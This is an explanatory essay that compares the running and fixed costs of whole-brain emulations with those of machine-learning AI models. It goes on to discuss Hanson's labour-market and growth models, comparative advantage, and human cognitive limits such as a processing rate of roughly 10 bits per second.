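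These results may understate what agents can do now. METR did not test the newest models, and it thinks its setup was inefficient. It also tested agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would have made little difference.

When an AI model fails at a task, an emulation still has to compete with a person who can do it for $150 or $200 an hour, so the emulation would help only if it could do something that the available people could not. If it took the same 16 hours as a human contributor, a 1% improvement would cost $640,000 in rent, more than 250 times what the person would charge.

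### The break-even point

The cost of an emulation's work depends on three numbers:

cost per subjective hour = chips × price per chip-hour ÷ speed-up

A subjective hour is an hour as the emulation experiences it, and the speed-up is how many times faster than real time it runs. Rearranging the formula gives the number of chips at which an emulation costs the same as a person:

chips = hourly wage × speed-up ÷ price per chip-hour

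If chips cost $2 an hour each, an emulation running in real time could use at most 100 of them before it cost more than a person paid $200 an hour. djbinder's central case needs 20,000. At five times real time, the emulation could use 500 chips, so the number it needs would still have to fall by a factor of 40. To match an AI model at $110 per human-equivalent hour, it would have to run in real time on 55 chips.

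The price of chips could fall instead. An emulation running on 20,000 chips would match the $200 hourly wage if each chip cost one cent an hour. But AI models run on the same kinds of chip, so they would become cheaper too. A lower chip price would therefore help emulations compete with people much more than with AI.

Memory makes the target of 100 chips especially hard to reach. A hundred H100s have 8 terabytes of memory, or less than half a bit for each of 170 trillion synapses, which isn't enough to record whether a synapse is weak or strong. Five hundred chips would provide just under two bits per synapse. At current rents, an emulation that keeps every synapse in this kind of memory therefore cannot match a $200 wage, however efficient its arithmetic is. Cheaper server memory could relax the limit if it were fast enough.

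#### If the brain needs much less computing

Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities is 10^15 FLOP/s, hundreds of times lower than djbinder's figure for an emulation. If 10^15 FLOP/s were also enough for an emulation, 15 H100s could do the arithmetic without using their tensor cores. Renting them would cost $30 an hour, well below the $200 wage.

But if the emulation still needed 2 petabytes of memory, reducing the arithmetic to 10^15 FLOP/s would save almost nothing. The table shows what would happen if it needed less memory as well, assuming every emulation runs in real time and a chip-hour costs $2.

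| What the emulation needs | H100s for arithmetic | H100s for memory | Rent per hour | Compared with a $200 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder's central case | 9,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s and one byte per synapse | 15 | 2,125 | $4,250 | 21 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s and 50 terabytes, as at level 3 of the 2008 roadmap | 15 | 625 | $1,250 | 6 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, ignoring memory | 15 | – | $30 | 0.15 times |

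At five times real time, the level 3 emulation would cost $250 an hour, close to the wage, but level 3 is probably too coarse to copy a particular person.

Even the $30 emulation might not be cheaper than AI. If developers trained an equally capable AI model, they could design it for the H100's tensor cores, which perform about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. If the model also fitted in one chip's memory, it would cost about $2 an hour to run.

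## Does copying spread the up-front cost as well for emulations as for AI models?

Copying spreads the up-front cost far more widely for AI models than for emulations. An operator could duplicate an emulation's file cheaply, but each running copy would need about 20,000 chips of its own, so few copies would ever run. A single copy of an AI model can serve hundreds of users at once. Emulations and AI models both cost billions of dollars to create, so almost all of the difference in cost comes from running them.

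### Adding in the fixed cost

The average cost of an hour's work is F/N + m, where F is the fixed cost, N the total hours worked and m the marginal cost.

For an emulation, F covers the scan and the update rules. The lowest estimates come to a little over $4 billion, while Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions.

The fixed cost of an AI model is harder to pin down, because the final training run is only a small part of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On paper, an H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the chips worked at 40% of that speed and rented for $2 an hour, the training run would cost

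10^27 ÷ (0.4 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $700 million

Developers spend much more than this on experiments, failed attempts and staff. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months before it released GPT-5. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year, according to news reports compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, though that includes running models for customers.

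The two fixed costs are therefore similar. The table uses $20 billion for each, with marginal costs of $40,000 for a real-time emulation and $110 for an AI model doing difficult research tasks.

| Total hours of work | Fixed cost per hour | Average cost, emulation | Average cost, AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20,000 | $60,000 | $20,110 |
| 10 million | $2,000 | $42,000 | $2,110 |
| 100 million | $200 | $40,200 | $310 |
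| 1 billion | $20 | $40,020 | $130 |

Even if the scan were free and the emulation had no other fixed cost, while the AI developer had to recover the full $20 billion, the AI model would still be cheaper after about 500,000 hours of work, which is what 250 people do in a year.

### How many hours each could work

Emulations could not work enough hours to reach the lower rows of the table. With 1% of the chips forecast for the end of 2026, operators could run 20 emulations, which together would work about 175,000 hours a year without rest. Spread over ten years of this work, a $20 billion fixed cost would add more than $11,000 to the cost of each hour. Running the emulations at five times real time would cut that to about $2,300, but they would still need more than a century to work 100 million hours.

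AI models already do far more work than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026. At $53 per agent-hour, a rough figure from OpenAI's own use, that would pay for about two billion agent-hours a year. This only indicates the scale, because much of the revenue comes from subscriptions and short conversations, and an agent-hour isn't a human-equivalent hour.

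The same figures give a rough fixed cost per hour. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If research budgets grew at the same rates, the two companies would spend about $60 billion on research in 2026, or $30 per agent-hour. Customers already pay some of that through the profit margin in list prices.

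### Why one set of weights can serve many users

To produce a token, a chip has to read a language model's parameters, or weights, from memory and do about two operations with each one. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each just fits on an H100 chip. Reading them all takes about 23 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip that served one person at a time would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory.

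Batching avoids this by reading the weights once for many conversations. In this example, the chip could do the arithmetic for about 330 conversations in the time it takes to read the weights once, so serving 330 people would take hardly longer than serving one. The real number is lower because the chip also has to store information about each conversation's text, and this model leaves only 10 gigabytes of memory free. Operators can make more room by spreading a model over several chips.

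Batching works because all users share the same weights, which stay fixed as the model works. A drawback of fixed weights is that the model can't learn a job the way a new employee does, except by keeping notes. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that AI companies might develop continual learning, which would make it harder for customers to switch to a rival. If continual learning meant separate weights for each customer, AI models would lose some of the benefit of sharing weights.

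### What copies of an emulation could share

Two emulations made from the same scan would start out identical, but each would change its own synapses as it learned, so each would need its own memory. Memory is already the main limit on the hardware, so it matters how much of it the copies could share.

The estimates below are this reference's own and are untested. They start from the hardware estimate with 16-bit numbers and no pruning, in which an emulation running alone needs 3.5 petabytes of memory, or about 44,000 H100s. That is about 20 bytes per synapse. Roughly four bytes record which neuron the synapse connects to, and the rest hold its strength and recent activity.

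| How the synapses behave | What the copies share | Separate memory per copy | H100s per extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn normally | The wiring table | 2.8 petabytes | 35,000 |
| Long-term learning is off | The wiring and lasting strengths | About 1 petabyte | 13,000 |
| Nothing about them changes | All synapse data | Less than 0.01 petabytes | 1,100 to 3,400 |

Sharing the wiring table saves only about a fifth. That saving would shrink over time, because brains form new synapses and lose old ones, so the operator would have to keep a list of changes for each copy. The operator could also try sharing the synaptic strengths and storing only the ones that had changed. But the variables that track recent activity change whenever a spike arrives, so they would soon differ between copies at almost every synapse.

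Even with long-term learning off, each synapse's response would still depend on how recently it had received a spike. Every copy would need its own record of this, and renting the hardware to store it would cost about $26,000 an hour per copy.

If the synapses never changed, the copies could share everything except the states of their neurons. The number of copies would then depend on how fast the chips could read the shared data. With each synapse receiving one spike a second, each copy would have to read all the shared data once a second. An H100 can read its full memory about 4 to 11 times a second when the data are scattered, so 4 to 11 copies could share the same data. Each copy would cost about $2,300 to $6,800 an hour, provided the neurons were simple enough that arithmetic wasn't the limit.

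Batching would not reduce this much further. All the conversations in an AI model's batch use the same weights at the same time, but emulation copies doing different work would have different neurons firing. If each neuron fires about once a second and a time step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, the chance that a second copy needs a particular neuron's synapses in the same step is only about 1 in 10,000, so the chips would have to fetch the data separately for nearly every spike.

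Freezing an emulation's synapses is the cheapest arrangement, but it produces the least useful worker, because the emulation could not remember what its employer told it an hour ago. An operator could restart it for each short task, but then it would compete with language models on the kind of work they do most cheaply.

### What further spending buys

An AI developer that spends another $20 billion on research can usually expect a better model. OpenAI's first GPT model took 18 quintillion operations to train in 2018, and Parekh notes that GPT-6 Astra took about 50 million times as many. Research also makes existing abilities cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing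 capacity of the world's AI chips grew only 2.6-fold.

A second brain scan would provide an emulation of another person. This could help a buyer who needs a chemist as well as a lawyer, but scanning the lawyer first would not make the chemist any better at chemistry. Schons estimates that even a later scan would cost tens of billions. Spending on better simulation software would lower the running cost of every emulation, but it would not make any of them more able than the person it copied unless someone also modified the emulation.

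Training also lets a developer pool experience by collecting examples from many tasks, training one new set of weights on them and installing it everywhere. But nobody has a method for merging what two emulations have learned. If one copy spent a year on tax law and another spent it on contract law, averaging their synaptic strengths would probably damage both sets of knowledge, because the copies might have used the same synapses for different things and grown new ones with no counterpart in the other copy. They could teach each other by talking, as people do, but at real-time speed the rent for the pair would be $80,000 an hour.

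The operator could teach one emulation what every copy needs to know and then duplicate it. A 500-hour course would cost $20 million in rent. If 20 copies then worked without rest for a year, the course would add only about $114 to the cost of each hour. The copies still wouldn't share what each learned separately on the job, which is much of what makes an experienced employee valuable.

### Skipping an education

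Copying an expert would save decades of education. A surgeon takes about 30 years to raise and train, but a copied surgeon could start work as soon as the operator had loaded the file. The first emulations may not provide this saving if they combine data from many brains.

The financial saving is small, because people already spread the cost of their education over a long career. If a specialist's education costs $500,000 and the specialist then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, the education adds about $6 to the cost of each hour. A $2 million education would add only $25, which is trivial beside $40,000 in rent.

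The time that copying saves could matter more. A government that needed 500 more specialists in a rare field could not train them within a month at any price. But 500 emulations would need ten million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's forecast supply for the end of 2026. Once a developer has trained an AI model, more copies are also available as soon as there are chips to run them, and they need far less hardware than emulations.

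A scan of a mid-career surgeon would not age, so the operator could keep the original file and still run copies from it a century later, restarting whenever a copy became tired or disturbed. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 3.5 petabytes would cost about $840,000 a year, less than one day's rent for a running emulation.

The scanned person's knowledge would still go out of date. An emulation of a surgeon scanned in 2050 would have to learn the operations developed between 2050 and 2060, at $40,000 an hour. The scan could also become obsolete if researchers later found that an emulation needed a protein the original team had not stained for.

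### How fast AI models lose value

AI models become outdated much faster, and Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken its base model within three. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's products earned about $6 billion in those four months and cost $4 billion to run. The gross profit of $2 billion did not cover the $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch.

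The competition has not eased since. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, passing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long a developer can charge a high price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best of them had trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January. In October, the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

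Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks individual models can be profitable even when the company that makes them is losing money. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model and earns $2 billion from it will still report a loss if it spends $10 billion on the next one in the same year. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that this argument assumes each model earns twice its training cost and customers keep paying for improvements. GPT-5 doesn't fit that pattern. Anthropic's figures look healthier. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, not including staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

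AI models' short lifetimes raise the price of their work, but not by enough to help emulations compete. Including salaries, marketing and other operating costs, GPT-5 cost about $10.7 billion, or 1.8 times its revenue. If OpenAI raised its prices by that factor to cover everything, the $53 agent-hour would cost $95. The $110 estimate for a human-equivalent hour would rise to only about $140, because the wages of the person checking the work would stay the same.

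The fixed cost of a $5 billion model would reach $40,000 per hour of work only if the model did 125,000 hours of work or less before a better one replaced it. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users while GPT-5 was the leading model, so 125,000 hours would be about half a second of work for each user.

When a developer replaces a model, it can still use what it learned from that model to build the next one. Sevilla and colleagues note that work on GPT-5, for example, probably helps with later models. The owner of a scan, meanwhile, would have a worker with the same abilities every year, competing against AI that kept getting better and cheaper. The scan's price could therefore fall even though the file would last indefinitely.

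## How would emulations fare in a labour market?

In a competitive labour market, an emulation would earn roughly the rent on its hardware, because another copy could undercut any that asked for more. The economist Robin Hanson has argued this since 1994, and he pictures an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. The argument is sound if emulations are the cheapest source of human-level work. If machine-learning AI can do the same work on fewer chips, the same competition would leave emulations with almost no work.

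### How copying pushes wages down

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer. (Hanson called emulations "uploads" then and "ems" later.) Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own job. The lawyer doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

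As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage any capable emulation will accept, another copy is worth making. Copying therefore increases the supply of lawyers until the wage falls to that minimum. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Many human lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose.

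Hanson later put the result to Gizmodo as a sum:

wage = hardware rent + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + a small extra payoff

An emulation's wage would need to cover the cost of running it, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. Training costs almost nothing per copy if there are many copies, so most of the cost is hardware rent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to fall within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He thinks this would happen by the time emulations of 1,000 people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

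Skilled workers would lose most of their wage premium too. A good lawyer earns more than a janitor partly because good lawyers are scarce, but an employer could copy the best lawyer as often as it liked. Hanson, in a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib, says that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. He assumes that enough emulations are willing to make copies and that they don't organise to keep wages up.

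### Which people employers would copy

If every emulation costs about the same to run, employers will want copies of the most productive person for each job, and a small advantage could win that person's copies nearly the whole market. Suppose the hardware costs $100 an hour and one accountant gets 10% more done than another. If copies of the better accountant charge $100, copies of the other can charge only about $91, which is less than the hardware costs.

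In 1994 Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. In *The Age of Em* he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", where a clan is all the copies of one person.

Employers would also favour people who ask for little. Hanson wrote in 1994 that investors would look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because these people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why most emulations wouldn't then be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. If they were, he thinks, most of the detailed picture of emulation society in Hanson's book would be wrong. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours a day, but he also expects them to have romance, politics and contests for status.

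Whichever of them is right, this kind of selection is a problem for the alignment advantage, which depends on scanning people whom others trust. Employers would choose people for their output and low demands. A scrupulous person who wanted evenings off, or who refused some kinds of work, would lose out to a more compliant one.

### The growth model

Hanson made the growth side of the argument in a 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It starts from a standard equation for an economy's output, Y:

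Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour, L, is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that can replace them, U. Each exponent determines how strongly output responds to that input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour produces about 0.25% more output.

Investors start to build replacement machines when a machine's wages would cover the yearly cost of owning it:

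yearly cost = P × (i + d)

Here P is the price of the machine, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the price falls. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. At 5% interest, a $100,000 machine would cost about $40,000 a year. Until machines become that cheap, computers make human workers more productive and wages rise with output per person. Afterwards, human wages follow the cost of a machine, so they also halve every two years. People who owned a share of the machines could still get richer.

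The steady growth rate, g, is

g = (a + αn + γd) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology and n is the growth of the human population. Hanson sets a at 1%, n at 1.5% and β at 0.5. When machines take over human work, labour's exponent moves from α to γ, because factories can now make workers in the same way as they make computers.

| Who does the work | α | γ | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
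|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with ordinary computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, with some jobs left to people | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines only | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth rises tenfold because rapidly cheapening computers matter far more to output, and the economy can spend its extra output on more of them.

A more realistic version of the model lets machines take over gradually, beginning with the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage. Suppose that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of job types as at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. By the model's equations, the human wage would fall by a quarter over those four years, while output per person more than doubled.

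In *The Age of Em*, Hanson goes further and expects the economy to double every few weeks. He bases this on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how growth sped up in earlier eras. The 2001 figures imply slower growth, but they are sensitive to the model's assumptions. In a variant where technology improves with experience, giving machines less than 4% of labour's role cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The direction of these results therefore seems more reliable than the numbers.

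U stands for any machine that can do a person's job, and Hanson mentions emulation as only one way of making such machines. The economy therefore grows just as fast if AI fills that role and there are no emulations.

### When AI is the cheaper worker

Hanson has always been open about assuming that emulations come first. He begins the 1994 article by supposing that AI is very hard to design, and in *The Age of Em* he assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he defines the age of em as the era after emulations become cheap enough to displace people from almost all jobs. He wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI was available at a competitive hardware cost. In a footnote, he suggests that the computers of the day might have been good enough for a slow AI contract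 lawyer.

Hanson also assumed much cheaper hardware. He was imagining molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has built. In his 1994 article, he supposed that running an emulation in real time takes 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) of memory. djbinder's central estimate for memory is 16 times as high. Even 125 terabytes would fill about 1,560 H100s, which would rent for $3,100 an hour.

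On djbinder's central estimate, an emulation's subsistence wage is 200 times what a senior professional earns, so the wave of copying would never start. Even copies of someone ten times as productive as the average professional would be 20 times too expensive. All the chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run only two copies of each of Hanson's 1,000 people.

Even if cheaper chips brought the rent below a human wage, an emulation might by then have to match the price of AI instead. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn in an economy where AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. If AI takes over a kind of work, the wage for it settles at

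wage = price of computing × amount of computing AI needs to do the same work

Suppose an AI lawyer needs 16 H100s, the upper end of djbinder's range for a leading model. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $32 an hour to run, so a human lawyer could charge the same. The human needs no chips and would keep the whole $32 as income. An emulated lawyer could also charge $32, but would owe $40,000 in chip rent.

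The rent for a chip might not stay at $2 an hour. If 16 chips could do work worth $200 an hour and chips were scarce, AI operators would bid the rent up towards $12.50 per chip-hour. At that rent, the emulation would cost $250,000 an hour. Better AI can therefore make emulations more expensive to run, at least until factories produce enough chips to meet demand.

### Does comparative advantage rescue the emulation?

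Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The weaker party does the work at which its disadvantage is smallest, which frees the stronger one to do what it does best. For the same reason, an emulation that is worse than AI at every task might seem to have a place in the economy.

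Emulations and AI rent the same chips. In an invented example, each worker can spend an hour either writing reports or making difficult decisions.

| Worker | Chips used | Reports in an hour | Or decisions in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| One emulation | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One biological human | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The AI uses 100 chip-hours to make one decision, which is enough to write ten reports. The human gives up only one report to make a decision, so the human should make the decisions. At $2 per chip-hour, using the AI for a decision costs $200, so the human can earn up to $200 an hour despite being far less productive than the AI.

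The emulation has the same comparative advantage as the human, but running it takes 20,000 chips away from AI. It makes one decision an hour, while AI could make 200 on the same chips. The emulation's operator therefore pays $40,000 for a decision that sells for $200.

Ricardo's argument depends on each party having its own resources. In his example, Portugal is better than England at making both wine and cloth, but English workers stay in England, so it still makes sense for them to make cloth. Chips, however, are not tied to emulation, because an operator can switch them to AI by loading a different file.

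Let *e* be the emulation's output per chip-hour on some task and *v* the price of each unit of output. Running the emulation pays only if *v* × *e* is at least the rent of a chip-hour. If AI produces *a* units per chip-hour on the same task, competition between AI operators keeps *v* at or below rent ÷ *a*, so *e* must be at least as large as *a*. The emulation must therefore match or beat AI's output per chip-hour on at least one task. In the example, it falls short by a factor of 200 even on its better task.

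#### What recent economics says about human wages

Comparative advantage gives biological humans some protection, but it ensures only a positive wage, which may be too low to live on. If AI needed one chip-hour for each decision instead of 100, the human in the example would earn $2 an hour. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI existed, but to stop rising with the economy, so that labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. He also expects people and AI to do some of the same work rather than specialise completely. A large enough AI sector would do every essential kind of work and set its price, and people would work alongside it at that price.

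Two other arguments for human employment don't carry over to emulations. *Five Misunderstandings About AI's Labor Impacts* points out that AI models cost more to run when they reason for longer, so hiring people may be cheaper even for tasks that AI does better. Expensive computing would also raise the cost of an emulation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI raises wages unless AI replaces labour very easily. Wages rise if σ < 1/α, where σ measures how easily AI replaces labour. If α is ordinary capital's share of income, and that share is a third, σ must be below 3. An emulation would count as AI capital in such a model, so the higher wages would go to people, not to the owners of emulations.

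#### Hanson's reply, and his view now

Hanson answers the objection about AI in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post from about three years after the book. He argues that computers have been gaining on people partly because chips improve while neurons don't. Emulations would run on the same chips, so AI would lose that advantage. Mental work is also varied, and he thinks brains integrate their abilities better than artificial software does, so emulations could stay competitive at many tasks for a long time. He considers his scenario relevant even if emulations collect only 10% of the world's income. In the book he gave it at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in the post he raises this to 80%.

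But access to the same chips doesn't help much if an emulation uses them far less efficiently. djbinder's central emulation occupies 1,250 to 2,500 times as many chips as one copy of a leading AI model. Mental work would have to vary enormously for AI to need that many extra chips on tasks that make up a tenth of world income. Hanson's bet in the post starts only when emulations are as cheap as the median human worker, so it doesn't address the hardware problem.

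He sounds less confident in a recent interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He says he has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future his book describes will arrive later than he had hoped. He no longer treats emulations as the obvious first kind of human-level AI, though he still sees "a substantial chance" that they will come first.

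### Work that could still cover the rent

An emulation could cover its rent by doing something that AI cannot do at any price. In Restrepo's terms, such a task requires infinite computing. A working emulation would make that amount finite, which would cap what people could charge for the task. At $40,000 an hour, the cap would rarely matter, because a buyer would need work that no AI could do and no available person would do for less. An example might be an urgent problem that only one expert could solve, if the emulation could run at five times real time.

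Emulations might be competitive in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to account for the observation that perception and movement take several orders of magnitude more computing than logic. People could then keep many physical jobs for a long time, even with advanced AI. An emulation would inherit a human brain's skill at controlling a body, and it might need less computing than AI for the hardest of these jobs. But it would need a robot body, and it would be competing with people who already have bodies.

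#### Working alongside AI

Human judgement can also be valuable in combination with AI. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model firms that need both coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so a low score in either one pulls it down sharply. A firm of coders has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Mixed teams of people can therefore outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person.

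Emulations of different people could form such teams too, whereas copies of a single AI model all have the same weaknesses. This gives reason to doubt that copies of a few dozen people would fill nearly every job, and Hanson conceded in 1994 that a family of copies might lack diversity of thought. But teamwork raises wages far too little to cover an emulation's costs. In the model's example, hiring writers raises a coder's wage from 1.49 to 4.13, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1. On djbinder's figures, an emulation would cost 1,250 to 2,500 units.

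A coordinator could be worth more, because good coordination makes everyone else in a team more productive. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which systems of several AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, because of problems such as information lost in handoffs between agents. If an emulated manager raised a team's output by 1%, the team would have to produce $4 million of work an hour to justify the rent. A human manager paid $200 an hour who achieved the same gain would need a team that produced only $20,000 an hour. The emulation would make sense only if the team were huge and no person could do the job, perhaps because the agents worked too fast for a person to follow.

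#### Legal limits on AI

A ban on advanced AI would remove emulations' main competitor and reduce demand for chips, which should make chips cheaper. But chips would still have to become 200 times cheaper before running an emulation cost as little as a professional's wage. A sudden glut might lower prices a lot for a few years, until manufacturers cut production.

Weaker laws would mostly create work for people rather than emulations. If a country required its judges to be human, an emulated judge would have to compete with living ones, assuming the law counted it as human. A tax on AI would have to raise the price of its work to about $40,000 per human-equivalent hour before employers preferred an emulation, but they would switch to hiring people once the price passed $200.

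## Do human mental limits put emulations at a disadvantage?

Human mental limits would put emulations at a disadvantage to machine-learning AI in most office work. Like the person it copied, an emulation could hold only a few things in mind at once, could do only one demanding task at a time and would need years to learn a new profession. Running in software would free it from ageing and most tiredness, but other limits come from how the brain is organised, which a faithful copy has to reproduce.

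### Which limits software would remove

*Artificial Stupidity* repeats the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in working memory, which stores what someone is currently thinking about. In later experiments that kept people from grouping or rehearsing the items, the number was closer to four. The article also lists the psychological refractory period among the brain's bottlenecks. Someone still responding to one signal typically reacts to the next a few tenths of a second late.

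The table also uses three older studies. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for nonsense syllables. In 1993, Anders Ericsson and colleagues asked violinists how much they had practised. In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid measured the effect of staying awake.

| Limit | Measured figure | What running in software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Four to seven items | Nothing |
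| Attention | One demanding task at a time | Copies can work side by side, each on its own hardware |
| Rate of choices | About 10 bits a second | A faster emulation makes more choices per hour, but no more per subjective hour |
| Fatigue | After 17 hours awake, people perform as if at a blood alcohol level of 0.05% | The operator can restart a rested copy |
| Forgetting | A day after learning a list, relearning it takes two-thirds of the original time | A saved file keeps the old memories, but a running copy still forgets |
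| Training | About 10,000 hours of practice by age 20 for the best violinists | Copying duplicates a skill, but a new one takes as long to learn |

Working memory and attention seem to depend on how the brain's circuits connect, so running an emulation faster doesn't improve them. At five times real time, an emulation would still lose track of a ten-part problem as a person would, but in a fifth of the time. Ten copies would have ten separate working memories, but they would have to explain their parts of the problem to one another in words, as people do.

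It is unclear whether emulations would need sleep. Sleep seems to help clear waste from the brain, and software doesn't produce that waste. But sleep also helps store memories, and it may scale back synapses that strengthened during the day. An emulation that never slept might therefore stop learning properly, even if its operator found a way to keep it from feeling tired.

### Ten bits a second

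Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people get through only about 10 bits of information a second, whatever they are doing. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what someone will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting the second from the first leaves out variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

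An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute hits about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for a dozen activities, some of which involve hardly any movement.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
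|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 2^65 possible positions, 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 2^226 possible orders, 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Seven to nine letters per glance | 28–45 |
| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

These are rough numbers. The reading figure implies 340 to 540 words a minute, faster than most people read. The estimate for the video game Tetris is 7 bits a second, but its inputs, 36 possible placements at three or four pieces a second, give 16 to 21. Neither discrepancy changes the order of magnitude. *The restless brain* gives an older, looser estimate of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness.

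#### Objections to the figure

People also take information in slowly, so slow fingers may not explain the typist's result. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that the early stages of perception also run at about 10 bits a second. Blindfolded cube solvers spend about as long looking at the cube beforehand as turning it, which suggests that their hands aren't the bottleneck.

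The result also depends on what the researcher counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites two measurements of speech, 39 bits a second for the sounds and 13 for the words. Zheng and Meister accept that the higher figure does not account for much of the redundancy in language.

A more serious objection is that the findings cover only conscious tasks. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called them "airtight" for those tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why the calculation excludes such processes. Someone turning a Rubik's cube chooses only which face to turn next. Gripping the cube, coordinating the muscles and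 correcting by touch take a lot of fast, precise control, but they add no bits because they serve that one choice.

Many people also feel that they think far more than they can say. Zheng and Meister consider this an illusion. Ten bits correspond to about 1,000 possible thoughts or actions in the next second, and because any one of them is possible, people feel as if they could have them all. Jiang is less certain, because all the measurements come from behaviour and the speed of any inner stream of plans is still unknown.

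The behavioural figure is more useful for comparing costs, because employers pay for output. An AI model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 170 bits a second by the same count of one bit per character, which is 17 times the typist's rate. The chips that run one emulation could support at least 2,500 conversations at that speed, producing more than 400,000 bits a second in total, compared with about 10 from the emulation, or 50 at its top speed.

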